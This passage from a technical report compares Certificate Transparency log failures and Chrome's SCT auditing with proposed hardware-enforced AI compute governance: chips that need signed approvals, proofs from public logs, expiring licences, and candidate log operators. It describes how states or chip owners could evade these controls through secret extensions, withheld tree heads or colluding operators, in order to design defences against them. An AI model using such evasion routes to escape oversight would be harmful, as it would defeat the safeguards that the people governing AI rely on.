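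Lehmkuhl had also asked about the sampling rate, since Google's design document gave 1 in 1,000 and the code gave 1 in 10,000. Chris Thompson of Chrome confirmed 1 in 10,000, which is also the figure in the comment beside this setting in Chromium's code. The code turns auditing on by default only in Google's own builds, excluding those for Android. Treitz and Künnemann found no SCT auditing in Firefox or Safari.

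### The chance of exposing a hidden certificate

Suppose an attacker shows an unlogged certificate to n people, and each of them has a chance p of exposing it. The chance that at least one does so is:

```
1 - (1 - p)^n
```

If every victim uses a copy of Chrome that audits, p is 1 in 10,000. That assumption is generous, because Meiklejohn and colleagues put Chrome's share of browser users at 65 per cent, and most browsing happens on phones. If one victim in four uses a copy that audits, p is 1 in 40,000.

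| People who receive the certificate | Chance of exposure, every victim's browser audits | Chance of exposure, one in four audits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.025% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 22% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The last row describes an attack about the size of the one on Iranian users in 2011. Chrome's auditing would almost certainly have caught that attack if the certificate had carried receipts from dishonest logs. An attack on ten journalists would almost certainly go unnoticed. To have a 95 per cent chance of exposing it, Chrome would have to check 26 per cent of certificates, about 2,600 times the present rate, even if all ten used a copy of Chrome that audits.

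Lehmkuhl understood that Chrome forgets its sampling decisions when it restarts. If so, a victim who restarts the browser and returns to the site every day for a month gets about thirty separate sampling decisions, which raises their chance of exposing the certificate to 0.3 per cent.

A careful attacker can also do better than the table suggests. Stark and Thompson warned that someone who controls the victim's network could block the reports. In *Retrying and persisting SCT audit reports*, Thompson (2020) planned for Chrome to store failed reports and retry them, but this helps only if the device later reaches Google over a connection the attacker doesn't control. The attacker could instead target people who use Android phones or Safari, for whom p is zero.

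Tom Ritter raised a subtler problem in 2021 with Google's proposal to compare only 12 bytes of each hash. That is enough to prevent accidental matches, but a dishonest CA can keep producing variants of a certificate until the shortened hash of one matches that of an entry already in a log. With the 5.8 billion certificates then in active logs, this would take about 2^64 attempts, which is expensive but probably within a state's means. DeBlasio expected the final length to be greater.

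Sampling detects accidents much better than targeted attacks. If a log loses 1,000 certificates and 50 people with auditing browsers visit each site, Chrome gets 50,000 chances to sample a missing certificate and is 99 per cent likely to notice the loss. In 2024 Chrome caught a missed deadline at Sectigo's Sabre 2025h1 log through this sampling. DeBlasio told Lehmkuhl that the auditing works well for finding unintended faults but "isn't an effective tool against a targeted attack".

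Lehmkuhl suggested checking less popular sites more often. If Chrome sampled the 5 per cent of visits that go to such sites at a rate of 1 in 2,500, it would check four times as many of them with about 15 per cent more queries overall. He thought private information retrieval, a family of methods that let a browser look something up without the server learning what, might make much higher rates practical for popular sites. The versions designed for CT that Meiklejohn and colleagues reviewed need two synchronised copies of each log, run by organisations that do not collude.

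### Where proofs and incident reports differ

The proofs cover attacks that nobody has observed. Two colluding logs can hide a certificate from every honest monitor, but incident reports could not establish this, because a successful attack produces no incident. Treitz and Künnemann's result holds however carefully the monitors read the logs, so more monitors would not help unless browsers also sent them certificates.

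In the formal model, a log is either honest or corrupted. The tests attribute a fault to the log whether a thief stole its signing key, its operator took a bribe or its server lost its queue. This fits Chrome's habit of treating faults as deliberate, but the model can't predict that databases will fail or that operators will ignore alarms. Incident reports show what goes wrong in practice and how often.

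Incident reports and measurements also test the model's assumption that a monitor recognises any false certificate it receives. An honest monitor can still miss certificates. *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, by Sun, Lin and colleagues, cites earlier tests with 6,000 domains in which monitors' results omitted between 12.6 and 52.3 per cent of the relevant certificates. Its own 52-day trial found 14 possible faults in six monitors. One of the six, Entrust's search service, treated capital and small letters as different, so an attacker could have hidden a false certificate from it by mixing them in the site's name.

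The proofs also assume that the checks take place, which requires a running log. Treitz and Künnemann acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the certificates that somebody checked. If a log answers a request for a missing certificate with a failed proof, the tests can show that the log is at fault. If it returns an error or nothing, the check never finishes and the tests are inconclusive. A dishonest operator who feared exposure would therefore do better to take the log offline than to answer. Chrome's uptime rule exists partly to deter this.

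## What a log failure would do to AI enforcement hardware

Chrome can drop a log within weeks because most certificates have a receipt from another log and browsers fetch a new list of trusted logs every day. Some AI safety researchers want chips that run a program only if it comes with a valid proof or a signed approval. If those chips also required evidence that each approval was in a public log, losing a log could stop them from running programs, and nobody could send them a new list the way Google sends one to browsers.

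### Who signs, and whether anyone records it

Tegmark and Omohundro build their proposal on provable contracts, which are rules that secure hardware checks before it allows an action. An AI chip under such a contract would run only code that comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a given specification. The chip can check the proof without a log, but it also needs to hold the right specification, which people decide. For this, they propose "meta-contracts", which might set a voting procedure for changing a contract. They also describe chips that need a steady supply of tokens, which a regulator could issue to approved projects. The tokens would expire quickly, so the regulator could shut down every AI system that depended on them by no longer issuing them. Tegmark and Omohundro don't specify who would vote or hold the keys, or mention a record of the signatures.

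*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), one of three 2025 reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors the data and instructions going in and out. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set the rules. If the owner failed to install regular updates, for example every three months, the second processor would block the chip.

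*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes a short program that a chip could use to check an update. The program takes the update, a set of signatures, a list of authorised signers with their public keys, and a number k. It accepts the update if at least k different authorised signers have validly signed it. It doesn't check whether anyone else has seen the update. The report does discuss logs, but they are records of the computations a chip has performed.

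A public log of signatures would help signers prove that they have not signed something, a problem that both reports raise. Petrie and Aarne think that proving somebody did not sign an update would probably take evidence from every device that holds the signer's key. Petrie and colleagues note that a state might want to show that it has issued no operating licence for a chip that inspectors cannot reach. If chips refused any licence that was not in a public log, the state could use the log to show this.

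In the third report, Aarne and Petrie want all approvers to sign each new set of rules, but they would let fewer of them extend the life of the old set, so that one refusal could not shut down every chip. This makes a secret extension possible. They suggest three remedies, and a public log is not among them:

- An extension could require more signatures, but then a few approvers could hold the others to ransom.
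- Chips could report which rules they are running, but a state could claim that some chips had gone missing and use them in a secret data centre.
- Each approver could keep its key inside a secure processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting extensions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

Other proposals also focus on the signing key. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) spreads the licence check over thousands of small circuits in the chip, and leaves multi-party approval and an audit log of the chip's computations to future work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends pursuing offline licences in parallel with FlexHEG. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), nobody has built a prototype in which several parties must sign before training starts, and it is an open question what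 should happen when one of them doesn't respond. In the *Resourced Authority* (2026) design, a slow online process issues licences. The chip enforces their limits offline and stops when they run out, so whoever holds the licence-signing key is the governing authority.

### Browsers and chips as users of a log

| | Browsers and certificates | Chips and approvals |
|---|---|---|
| New entries | About 14.5 million a day in Tuscolo alone | Perhaps thousands in all |
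| How long the log must last | Certificates issued since March 2026 are valid for at most 200 days | A generation of chips stays useful for frontier AI for about 2.7 to 3.9 years |
| Contact with the outside | The browser fetches a new list of logs every day | The owner delivers updates, and some chips have no network connection |
| Who could report a hidden entry | The victim's browser | The owner of the chip, who may benefit from it |
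| Who can remove a log | Google or Apple, each for its own browser | All the approvers together |

The number of entries depends on what the approvers log. Logging only rule changes would produce a handful of entries a year. If ten million chips each needed their own licence every three months, the log would grow by about 110,000 entries a day, less than 1 per cent of Tuscolo's growth. If each chip needed a new token every hour, it would grow by 240 million a day, about 17 times as much as Tuscolo. The approvers could avoid that volume by logging only the regulator's grants to projects, not every token.

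A small log is easy to check. With 10,000 entries, the hashes for the whole log take up 320 kilobytes, and an inclusion proof takes 448 bytes. Approvers can also wait an hour for an entry to be published, unlike a CA with a customer waiting for a certificate. A chip could therefore require an inclusion proof instead of a receipt, along with countersignatures from witnesses that had checked the log for conflicting versions. All of this could be delivered with the update on a memory stick.

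Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licences to isolated chips through data diodes, devices that let data through in one direction only. Such a chip could not report anything to an auditor, including a suspicious approval. A chip that spends two years in storage also comes out with a two-year-old list of logs.

Even a connected chip would be a poor auditor. When Chrome samples a hidden certificate, the browser's user is the victim, and nothing in the browser is working for the attacker. But if a state secretly extends an old set of rules for its own data centres, the chips that receive the extension belong to the people who asked for it. Those people have no reason to report it and could block any report, so the chance that any chip exposes the signature is close to zero, however many chips there are. The check has to happen inside the chip, before it accepts the approval.

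There is also no agreed authority that could expel a bad log the way Google can. Under Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, every approver has to sign a change to the rules, which would presumably include the list of accepted logs. A state could then veto the removal of a log that had helped it cheat.

### Which causes of failure would remain

A log with a few thousand entries would avoid most of the overload failures because it needs neither early receipts nor a database. Of Ayer's 23 failures, 16 came from early receipts, probable early receipts or databases. Losing the data would also be less serious, since every approver could keep a full copy and help the operator restore it. But an operator could still restore an old backup and sign a second version of the record, as Venafi did.

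Configuration mistakes can happen at any volume. A test system that shares a key with the real log, as at Izenpe, could produce two conflicting records. If a log signed with the wrong key, as Sabre did for 20 hours, chips would refuse the new rules. This would do little harm if the approvers had weeks to spare, but a lot if the old rules were about to expire.

A flipped bit would be less likely in a small log, and several machines could recompute the whole tree before each signature. Without that check, the damage would be as permanent as in Yeti 2022. The chips would keep running, though, because inclusion proofs for the other entries would still match the signed root. Only a monitor that downloaded the whole log would find the fault.

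Weak keys would be a bigger problem for chips than for browsers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a circuit design by Petrie that checks ECDSA signatures using public keys wired into permanent memory. If chips like this used P-256 and the curve is as weak as Valsorda suspects, no update could repair them. Petrie and Aarne recommend quantum-resistant signatures for updates.

Neglect would probably be a worse problem for an approval log than for a certificate log. An approval log might receive no entries for three months, so its operator could discover a fault on the day the chips needed new rules. DigiCert ignored alerts for 11 days in 2025, even though the log was receiving certificates constantly. A daily test entry would help if someone outside the operator's organization checked that it appeared.

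The operator also has to keep running the log for as long as the chips are in use. At least four of the operators whose logs Chrome accepted in 2015 (Certly, Izenpe, Symantec and Venafi) no longer ran an accepted log by October 2019.

### When a log disappears

Suppose the approvers are three states, and a chip accepts new rules only with all three signatures and an inclusion proof from each of two logs, A and B. The current rules arrived on 1 March and expire on 1 June. On 10 April the operator of log A finds, as DigiCert did in 2020, that an outsider may have copied its signing key, and destroys the key.

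If the chip stops when a proof is missing, this happens:

1. On 10 April nothing changes, because the chip has already checked the current rules.
2. The approvers sign new rules that replace log A with a new log, C. The chip rejects them because they have no proof from log A, which can no longer sign anything.
3. The approvers have 52 days to find another way to change the list. It is inside a case that wipes its secrets, and may disable the chip, if somebody opens it.
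4. On 1 June every chip under the agreement stops, in all three states.

The operator could have prevented this by keeping the key until log A had recorded the new rules. Google encourages operators of retired logs to delete their keys instead, which is safe because browsers get their list from Google and not through the log. Keeping the key also works only if all three states sign in time. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state that had bypassed the restrictions on its own chips could refuse to sign and let everyone else's chips stop. A log operator could also make chips stop by refusing to sign.

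Extending the old rules would help only if the extension needed no proof from log A, but then a state could sign an extension in secret, which the log is meant to prevent.

A chip could avoid the shutdown by continuing to run when a proof is missing. Suppose it stops requiring proofs from any log that has sent it no new tree head for 30 days. The owner controls what reaches the chip, and so can withhold the tree heads from both logs, wait 30 days, and load a secret extension. The chip cannot distinguish a failed log from one that its owner has cut off. Chrome's 70-day timeout has a similar weakness, but a browser that stops enforcing CT still checks the CA's signature. The chip could instead keep running under its old rules after they expire, but then an owner who prefers those rules can stop installing updates.

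Petrie and colleagues apply the same reasoning to off-switches. They think only a licence that expires can reliably turn a chip off, because an owner could block a stop signal. An owner could also block a warning that a log's key had been stolen, and the chips would go on accepting forged proofs. The chips' trust in each log therefore needs an expiry date too, and renewing it needs another signed update.

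### The apps that relied on Chrome's list

Some apps check certificate receipts themselves, using code libraries that download Chrome's list of logs. Google does not permit this. According to Google's *Upcoming changes for applications using Chrome's CT Log Lists*, necessary updates to the list had severely broken such apps several times. When Google tried to switch off an old version of the list, so many apps had trouble that it decided to freeze the lists instead.

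In January 2026 DeBlasio announced in *Upcoming changes for 3p applications relying on Chrome's CT Log Lists* that the lists these apps receive would get no new logs. Google's servers try to recognise the apps by their requests and send everyone else the current list. A frozen list becomes useless as its shards expire. The older of the two frozen lists has no real logs for certificates that expire in 2027 or later, and the newer one has none for those expiring from 1 July 2027. DigiCert warns customers in *Use only current Google-provided Certificate Transparency Enforcement Libraries* (2026) that connections will then fail even though the certificates are valid and properly logged.

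Rob Stradling of Sectigo suggested adding the two mimics, whose private keys are public, as a last resort for apps that users won't update in time. DigiCert advises developers to remove the library from their apps instead.

Google also planned test failures of up to four hours each between July and November 2026, in which the apps' lists would contain only the mimics. In June an app operator asked Google, in *Freezing log lists and adding mimic logs Requirements* (方一格, 2026), to keep three logs working during the tests, saying that millions of users with old versions would otherwise lose their connections. DeBlasio refused because Google could not check the figure. He also pointed out that the request misidentified all three logs. It attributed one to Venafi, which had lost its place in 2017. Stradling worked out from the receipts' timestamps that the app's certificate was in two DigiCert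 logs and one of Google's.

In the example of the three states, the operator of log A could have created a mimic by publishing its key instead of destroying it. The approvers could then have made the missing proof themselves, and the chips would have kept running. But log A would no longer have protected anyone, so a state could have hidden an extension with only log B's help.

The comparison has limits. No log had failed, and the apps were using the list without permission. Unlike the apps, FlexHEG chips would also force their owners to install updates. But Google could add the mimics on its own because the apps fetched the list from its servers, whereas the chips would need an update that all the approvers had signed.

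### Requiring some logs but not all

Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips whose rules have expired could revert to a baseline set, which would always allow small clusters and some workloads known to be safe. A log failure would then stop frontier training but not everyday use of approved models. But nobody could reliably force owners to update the baseline, so any loophole in it could stay open.

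Chips could also require proofs from any k of n logs. A dishonest approver would then need the help of k logs to hide a signature, and chips would stop only after n − k + 1 logs had failed. For illustration, the last column of the table assumes that each log has a 10 per cent chance per year of failing permanently, that failures are independent, and that nobody replaces a lost log during a chip's four-year life.

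| Proofs required | Dishonest logs needed to hide an approval | Failed logs needed to stop the chips | Chance that the chips stop within four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 | 57% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 27% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 23% |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 5% |

If the approvers replaced any lost log at the next three-monthly update, the risk with two proofs out of three would fall from 27 per cent to about 3 per cent, because two logs would have to fail in the same quarter. With two out of two, the approvers could not replace a log that had already stopped signing. The 3 per cent figure assumes that all the approvers, including the state whose log has failed, agree on a replacement every time. It also assumes that logs fail independently, but logs run by the same operator may not, as DigiCert's four retirements in 2025 suggest.

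## Who could credibly run logs for AI enforcement hardware

Requiring a chip to check proofs from several logs adds little protection if one organisation or government controls them all. The hardware proposals do not specify who would run a log of approvals, and specialists on certificate logs have not written about AI chips. Any answer must therefore be inferred from the track record of certificate logs and from a few logs that other systems use.

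*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides an international AI agreement into its rules, the institution that enforces them and the technical mechanisms, and compares the mechanisms in eight proposals. Four include kill-switches, four require an authority's approval before training, and three include offline licences in a chip's firmware. The comparison doesn't cover the institution that would give those approvals.

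### What an operator has to get right

An operator needs the skill to notice its own faults. Outsiders were the first to notice 17 of the 26 certificate-log faults listed earlier, including several at large companies such as DigiCert and Sectigo.

The operator should also be independent, in both ownership and funding, of whoever signs approvals, because the log exists to expose any signatures they make in secret. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that did not get a top rating from one agency went to another (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). A state that paid its own log operator could shop around in the same way.

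Operators should be independent of one another too. WoSign and StartCom ran separate logs, but WoSign owned StartCom, and both logs issued receipts for certificates that they never added.

Funding has to last as long as the chips, up to about four years, and several early certificate-log operators did not last that long.

A government could order an operator to hide an entry or hand over its key. In *Follow up from weekly meet*, Rasmus Dahlberg recalls the dispute over the FBI's demand that Apple help it get into an attacker's iPhone. He argues that if the phone had accepted only publicly logged updates, outsiders could have watched for a special update. The same rule would give a government that wanted secrecy a reason to pressure the log operator.

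The remaining test concerns the whole system. Somebody has to be able to expel a failing log, as Google does for Chrome.

### Rekor, Sigsum, Go, Apple and Meta

Five logs outside the web show how other systems have handled these questions.

Rekor is the public log of Sigstore, an open-source system for signing software. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, runs the main copy. According to Evan Anderson, an engineer at the software company Stacklok, member companies lend engineers to a shared on-call rota, and the team holds monthly practice days. The infrastructure, including the databases and key management, runs on Google's cloud. Some test programs run on Microsoft's cloud so the team can tell a network fault from a failure of Sigstore itself.

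Chainguard, GitHub, Google, Red Hat and Stacklok later staffed the rota. Sigstore reported that the log met its 99.5 per cent availability target, which allows about 44 hours of downtime a year. Anyone can check the log with a monitor Sigstore provides. Before general availability, Sigstore ran the service on a best-effort basis and sometimes reset its data, which an approval log could never do.

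Changing Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, has proved harder than running it. *Rekor Evolution* announced that the old version would stay the default, because the new one would break some users' software and the move to post-quantum cryptography would break more. Chips would be even harder to change. A flipped bit in a log entry would cause similar trouble. In *Handing random bitflips*, a developer who writes as haydentherapper explained that Rekor's team would start a new shard if it could not repair the entry. If a log for chips did the same, the chips would need a new list of logs.

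Sigsum is a free log system in which verifiers reject any signature made with a given key if it is missing from the log. Users submit signed checksums, so the log does not reveal the files themselves (Rudberg 2026, *Named policies for Sigsum*). This could help with approvals, since a state might not want to publish the terms of a licence, though the number of entries would still be visible. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

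Sigsum relies on witnesses to countersign its tree heads. Dahlberg explains why with the example of an isolated iPhone, which cannot compare its view of the log with those of other devices, so the evidence that everyone sees the same log has to arrive with the update. An AI chip without a network connection has the same limitation.

The Swedish company Glasklar Teknik operates Sigsum's main log. In January 2025, a participant on the project's mailing list knew of no other log that was meant to run reliably, and Rasmus Dahlberg (2025) expected it to take a while before users had a good choice of independent operators with plans for staying in business. More witnesses do not always help, because they can share software or an operator. Sigsum has told everyone who uses its installation package to upgrade because of bugs in their shared witness software. The ArmoredWitness network can serve many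 logs, but Google's TrustFabric team operates it, so Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* counts one independent organisation behind it.

The Go programming language has a checksum database, a log that lets developers check that they are downloading the same code as everyone else. Go's early design discussion described logs run by several organisations as the ideal, but the Go team at Google provides the default log. Ayer has audited it since 2020 with a program called Source Spotter. In *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (2025), he reports that he rebuilt 2,672 published versions of the Go tools from source and that all of them matched the log.

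Ayer also found an entry in Go's log for a version that Google had released by mistake, and nobody can remove that entry. An approval signed by mistake would stay in its log too, so chips would need a way to recognise a later entry that cancels it. Go's log shows that a single operator can work well for years if a capable outsider checks it, although much of the checking that outsiders can rely on again depends on Ayer.

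Apple's log for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too large for an iPhone, is closer to the AI hardware case. In a passage quoted by 9to5Mac, Apple promised that users' devices would send data only to servers that can prove they run publicly logged software. Apple writes the software, owns the servers and runs the log, so the check on Apple comes from outside researchers, who can inspect every production version.

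Meta chose an outside operator for a similar service in WhatsApp. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes how users' phones check the server's software against a ledger kept by another company, which NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) identifies as Cloudflare. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* reports that the ledger also lists revoked items and authorised machines.

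Six consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits examined the service before its launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 findings. Three faults in the way the service logged its software would have kept researchers from finding every version that handled users' data, and Meta fixed them. Another finding is that the ledger depends on a single honest party. Handing a log to an outsider therefore removes the owner's control but not the dependence on one operator. Cloudflare, the outsider here, also audits WhatsApp's separate log of users' encryption keys.

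### Eight kinds of candidate

Nobody has rated candidates for an approval log, so the ratings below are inferences from what each kind of organisation has done elsewhere.

| Candidate | Operating skill | Independent of approvers | Funding for a chip's life | Control by one government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing CT operators | Proven, with failures | Mostly | Strong for the large ones | Five of eight are American |
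| Chip makers | Untested with logs | Weak if they sign firmware | Strong | High |
| Cloud companies | Strong | Weak, since they own the chips | Strong | High |
| AI developers | Untested with logs | Weak, since they need approvals | Uncertain | High |
| Government AI institutes | Untested with logs | None if their state is an approver | Depends on politics | Complete |
| International body | Does not exist yet | Depends on its voting rules | Depends on member states | Low |
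| Non-profits and universities | Proven at Let's Encrypt | Strong | Depends on donors | Varies |
| Small specialists | Good, but a short record | Strong | Weak | High for each, low for a mixed group |

Existing certificate log operators have the strongest case on skill, because they have made their mistakes in public for ten years. Let's Encrypt plans to run logs for the foreseeable future and invites others to start (*Reflections on a Year of Sunlight*, 2025). An extra log with a few thousand entries would cost any of the eight operators almost nothing. The main objection is that most are based in one country. Google would also be logging permissions for its own business, since it builds AI models and designs and rents out AI chips.

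Chip makers already know how to make a chip's behaviour depend on a signature. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cites Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences that unlock chip functions. But a company that can sign firmware could make the chip skip the log check, so a log it ran itself would not constrain it. Aarne and Petrie add that chip makers rush products to market at the expense of security testing, and that buyers are poorly placed to judge the result. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to reduce reliance on chip makers by checking the traffic that enters and leaves a whole data centre.

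Cloud companies can keep a service running after losing a building, and they have staff on duty at all hours. But they own many of the chips that the approvals would restrict. They are also likely to host the other operators, as Google hosts Rekor, so they are better suited to hosting logs than to running them.

AI developers would make good monitors, because each would want to catch a rival that had secretly received looser rules and would notice if its own approvals vanished. They are less suited to running the log, because the approvals bind them. Kalkar and colleagues describe how frontier companies now choose and pay their own evaluators and largely control what becomes public. A log operator paid by these companies would face the same pressure as those evaluators.

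Government AI institutes have legal authority and experience handling secrets. Kalkar and colleagues report that a US draft bill of June 2026 would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, license independent organisations to assess frontier models. But if the United States signs approvals, its agency would be checking its own government. Kalkar and colleagues also warn that government bodies are vulnerable to political shifts, funding limits and salary caps. An institute from a country that signs no approvals would avoid this conflict of interest, but not the budget risk.

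An international body is the only candidate that no single government would control. Aarne and Petrie think the states involved would eventually need one. It would set a standard for the chips, oversee their production with staff from each major bloc on site, and keep a register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres. A log of approvals would fit beside that register, though Aarne and Petrie do not suggest one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, would ban groups of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. It would initially give inspectors continuing access to the chips.

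Other proposals leave the choice open. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) allows the verifier to be a government body or a third party, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls for a trusted system of verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which combines records of declared material with inspections, cameras and satellite images. It notes, however, that inspections are labour-intensive and cannot be continuous.

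Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. This suggests that inspectors could load the log's latest tree head into isolated chips by hand, so that the chips' owner no longer controls which tree head they receive. No proposal mentions this use of inspectors. The main objection is that the body that would send them does not exist, and according to the proposed treaty, there is not yet the political will to create it.

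Non-profits have no stake in which approvals go through, and Let's Encrypt and the Open Source Security Foundation show that they can run large logs. Their weakness is funding, and Kalkar and colleagues describe two ways to protect it. Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million over six years, though the board still needs Meta to add money. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from both the US government and carmakers and keeps its reviewers separate from its funders. Universities could use the same methods, but none of the eight certificate log operators is a university, so it is unknown how well they would run a log.

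Small specialists have run the new kind of log well so far. IPng's first production log started on one machine near Zürich with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to its *Introducing Static CT Log* (2025). A log of a few thousand approvals would need far less memory. The objection to small specialists, which Geomys's flat phone battery illustrates, is that two or three people cannot guarantee that one of them will always be available, let alone for four years.

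### Three proofs out of five

No candidate passes every test, so the chips would need proofs from a mixed group. Let n be the number of operators, k the number of proofs that a chip requires, and q the share of the time that each operator is unavailable. New approvals are blocked when more than n − k operators are down at once:

```
P(blocked) = sum over j from n-k+1 to n of  C(n,j) * q^j * (1-q)^(n-j)
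```

C(n,j) is the number of ways to choose j operators out of n. With five operators, three required and each available 99 per cent of the time, approvals are blocked when three, four or five are down:

```
three down:  10 * 0.01^3 * 0.99^2 = 0.0000098
four down:    5 * 0.01^4 * 0.99   = 0.00000005
five down:        0.01^5          = 0.0000000001
total                             = 0.00000985, or about 0.001%
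```

The last two columns of the table apply if a dishonest log can show one version of its record to the chip and a different version to everyone else.

| Proofs required | Approvals blocked | Time per year | Dishonest operators needed to hide an approval | Refusing operators needed to block one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 1.99% | 174 hours | 2 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.030% | 2.6 hours | 2 | 2 |
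| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 5 minutes | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.098% | 8.6 hours | 4 | 2 |

Even the downtime under two out of two would rarely matter for rules that change every three months, because the approvers can try again the next day, but it would matter for tokens that expire every hour.

These figures all assume that the operators fail independently. Suppose that three of the five depend on one region of one cloud, and that the region has one outage a year like the one that stopped Let's Encrypt's Twig log for 2 hours and 18 minutes. That outage alone would block approvals for 27 times the downtime calculated for the whole year. If only two of the five depend on the region, approvals stop only when one of the other three is also down, and the outage adds about four minutes on average.

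Sharing a cloud provider can also reduce the number of conspirators needed to hide an approval. If three operators keep their signing keys in one cloud company's key service, as Rekor's operators do with Google's, someone inside that company with enough access could sign for all three, even if every operator were honest.

Shared software is worse for availability because one bug can stop all five logs, and setting k below five doesn't help. Anyone who slipped a back door into the program could also control every log. Chrome's early rule for static logs also required a receipt from an older log. An approval system could similarly require proofs from logs that run at least two different programs.

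If three of the five operators are in one country, its government can order all three to sign a hidden approval, or to refuse to sign an approval, without any technical access. Having several honest operators then helps only if one of them disobeys or leaks the order. If two operators are in one country, two in another and one in a third, it takes at least two governments to hide or block an approval this way.

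The table implies one rule for all these cases. No single cloud, program, owner or government should reach more than k − 1 operators, because it could then hide an approval alone. It also should not reach more than n − k, because it could then block an approval alone. For three out of five, both limits are two. For two out of five or four out of five, the smaller limit is one, so three out of five tolerates the most overlap.

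Today's certificate log operators barely satisfy the rule. Of the 56 possible groups of five from the eight operators, only ten have at most two American operators, even if Geomys counts as European. All ten include TrustAsia, Geomys and IPng. Let's Encrypt, Geomys and IPng all run production logs on Sunlight, so a group with all three would break the rule on software unless IPng used its other program. Excluding Let's Encrypt leaves six groups, and also excluding Google as an AI developer leaves three. All three include TrustAsia, which signed contradictory records in 2020.

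Alternatively, each approving state could run its own log. If chips required a proof from every state's log, no state could be deceived without the help of its own operator, but any state could stop everyone's chips by refusing to record an approval. Aarne and Petrie's design already has this problem because a state can withhold its signature, and state-run logs would give each state a second veto.

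### Who would judge the operators

Google can remove a log from Chrome's list, but it also runs logs, and in 2016 it had to judge its own. Kalkar and colleagues propose a way to avoid this kind of conflict in overseeing organisations that evaluate AI systems. A designation body would decide which organisations qualify and would do no evaluations itself. It would review a random sample of their past work, plus high-stakes cases and credible complaints. It would set deadlines for fixing minor faults, pause new assignments for serious or repeated ones, and could withdraw an organisation's status.

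A separate administrator would collect fees from the companies and select and pay the evaluators. For logs, this would mean a judge that runs no log, signs no approvals and owns no chips. Chip owners would pay a levy to fund the log operators, and neither owners nor approvers could withhold the money from an operator they disliked. Kalkar and colleagues did not write about logs, and their examples are mostly national. Three rival states would still have to agree on the judge.

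Each chip also has to receive the judge's decision. If every approver must sign that decision, a cheating state can veto it, but if a majority is enough, two of three states can expel the log that the third trusts most. One compromise would be to let a majority suspend a log for a stated fault, require unanimity to add one, and program chips to refuse any suspension that would leave fewer than four of the five logs.

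Dropping a log that has signed two contradictory tree heads needs no vote, because the signatures prove the fault. The first set of rules could tell chips to drop a log as soon as any approver supplies both tree heads. A cheating state would keep this proof away from its own chips unless inspectors could load it. A thief who stole an honest log's key could sign contradictory tree heads to get the log dropped, which is a reason to keep a spare log.

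Infrequent updates to a chip's list of logs are less of a problem than they seem. Apple can update its own list of certificate logs only a few times a year, Bailey Basile explained in *Call for 2027 Log Shards*, and chips whose rules last three months would get about four new lists a year. Faster updates are possible. The witness in Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* reloads a list from witness-network.org every 15 minutes, but it is a test system with a permanent connection. Chips would have to rely on spare logs until the next update.

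### A few large operators or many small ones

Those who prefer a few well-resourced operators can point to Go and Rekor. One organisation has run Go's log for years without a known contradiction, and five companies share one rota for Rekor instead of running five weak logs. Large organisations also have the resources to write their own software, as Cloudflare did. Small operators mostly run Sunlight or Google's TesseraCT, so seven small logs might depend on only two programs.

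Some people favour having many independent organisations run the logs, as Transparency.dev does for witnesses. If the operators really are independent, many less reliable logs can work better than a few more reliable ones. With seven operators that are each available 95 per cent of the time and four proofs required, approvals would be blocked for about 1.7 hours a year. With three operators at 99 per cent and two proofs required, they would be blocked for 2.6 hours. Hiding an approval would also take four dishonest operators instead of two. An approval log is so small that the usual advantages of scale hardly apply.

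The main disagreement is about how independent operators are and how long they will last, and evidence could settle much of it. Nobody has published the most useful figure, the rate of fatal failures per operator per year, separately for large and small operators. If a group of small operators had no fatal failure in m operator-years, the 95 per cent upper bound on their yearly rate would be about 3/m. Showing that the rate is below 5 per cent would therefore take 60 operator-years without a fatal failure, such as 20 operators for three years. Geomys and IPng together have about three operator-years, and IPng has already retired one shard.

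Assuming that operators fail independently overstates the benefit of having more of them, and records of failures that hit several operators at once would show by how much. The clearest case so far is WoSign and StartCom, which had a shared owner. In one drill, an operator's lead engineer could step aside for a month without warning to see whether the log keeps running. In another, the approvers could agree to have some operators hide a test approval without telling the monitors, then count how many monitors find it and how long they take.
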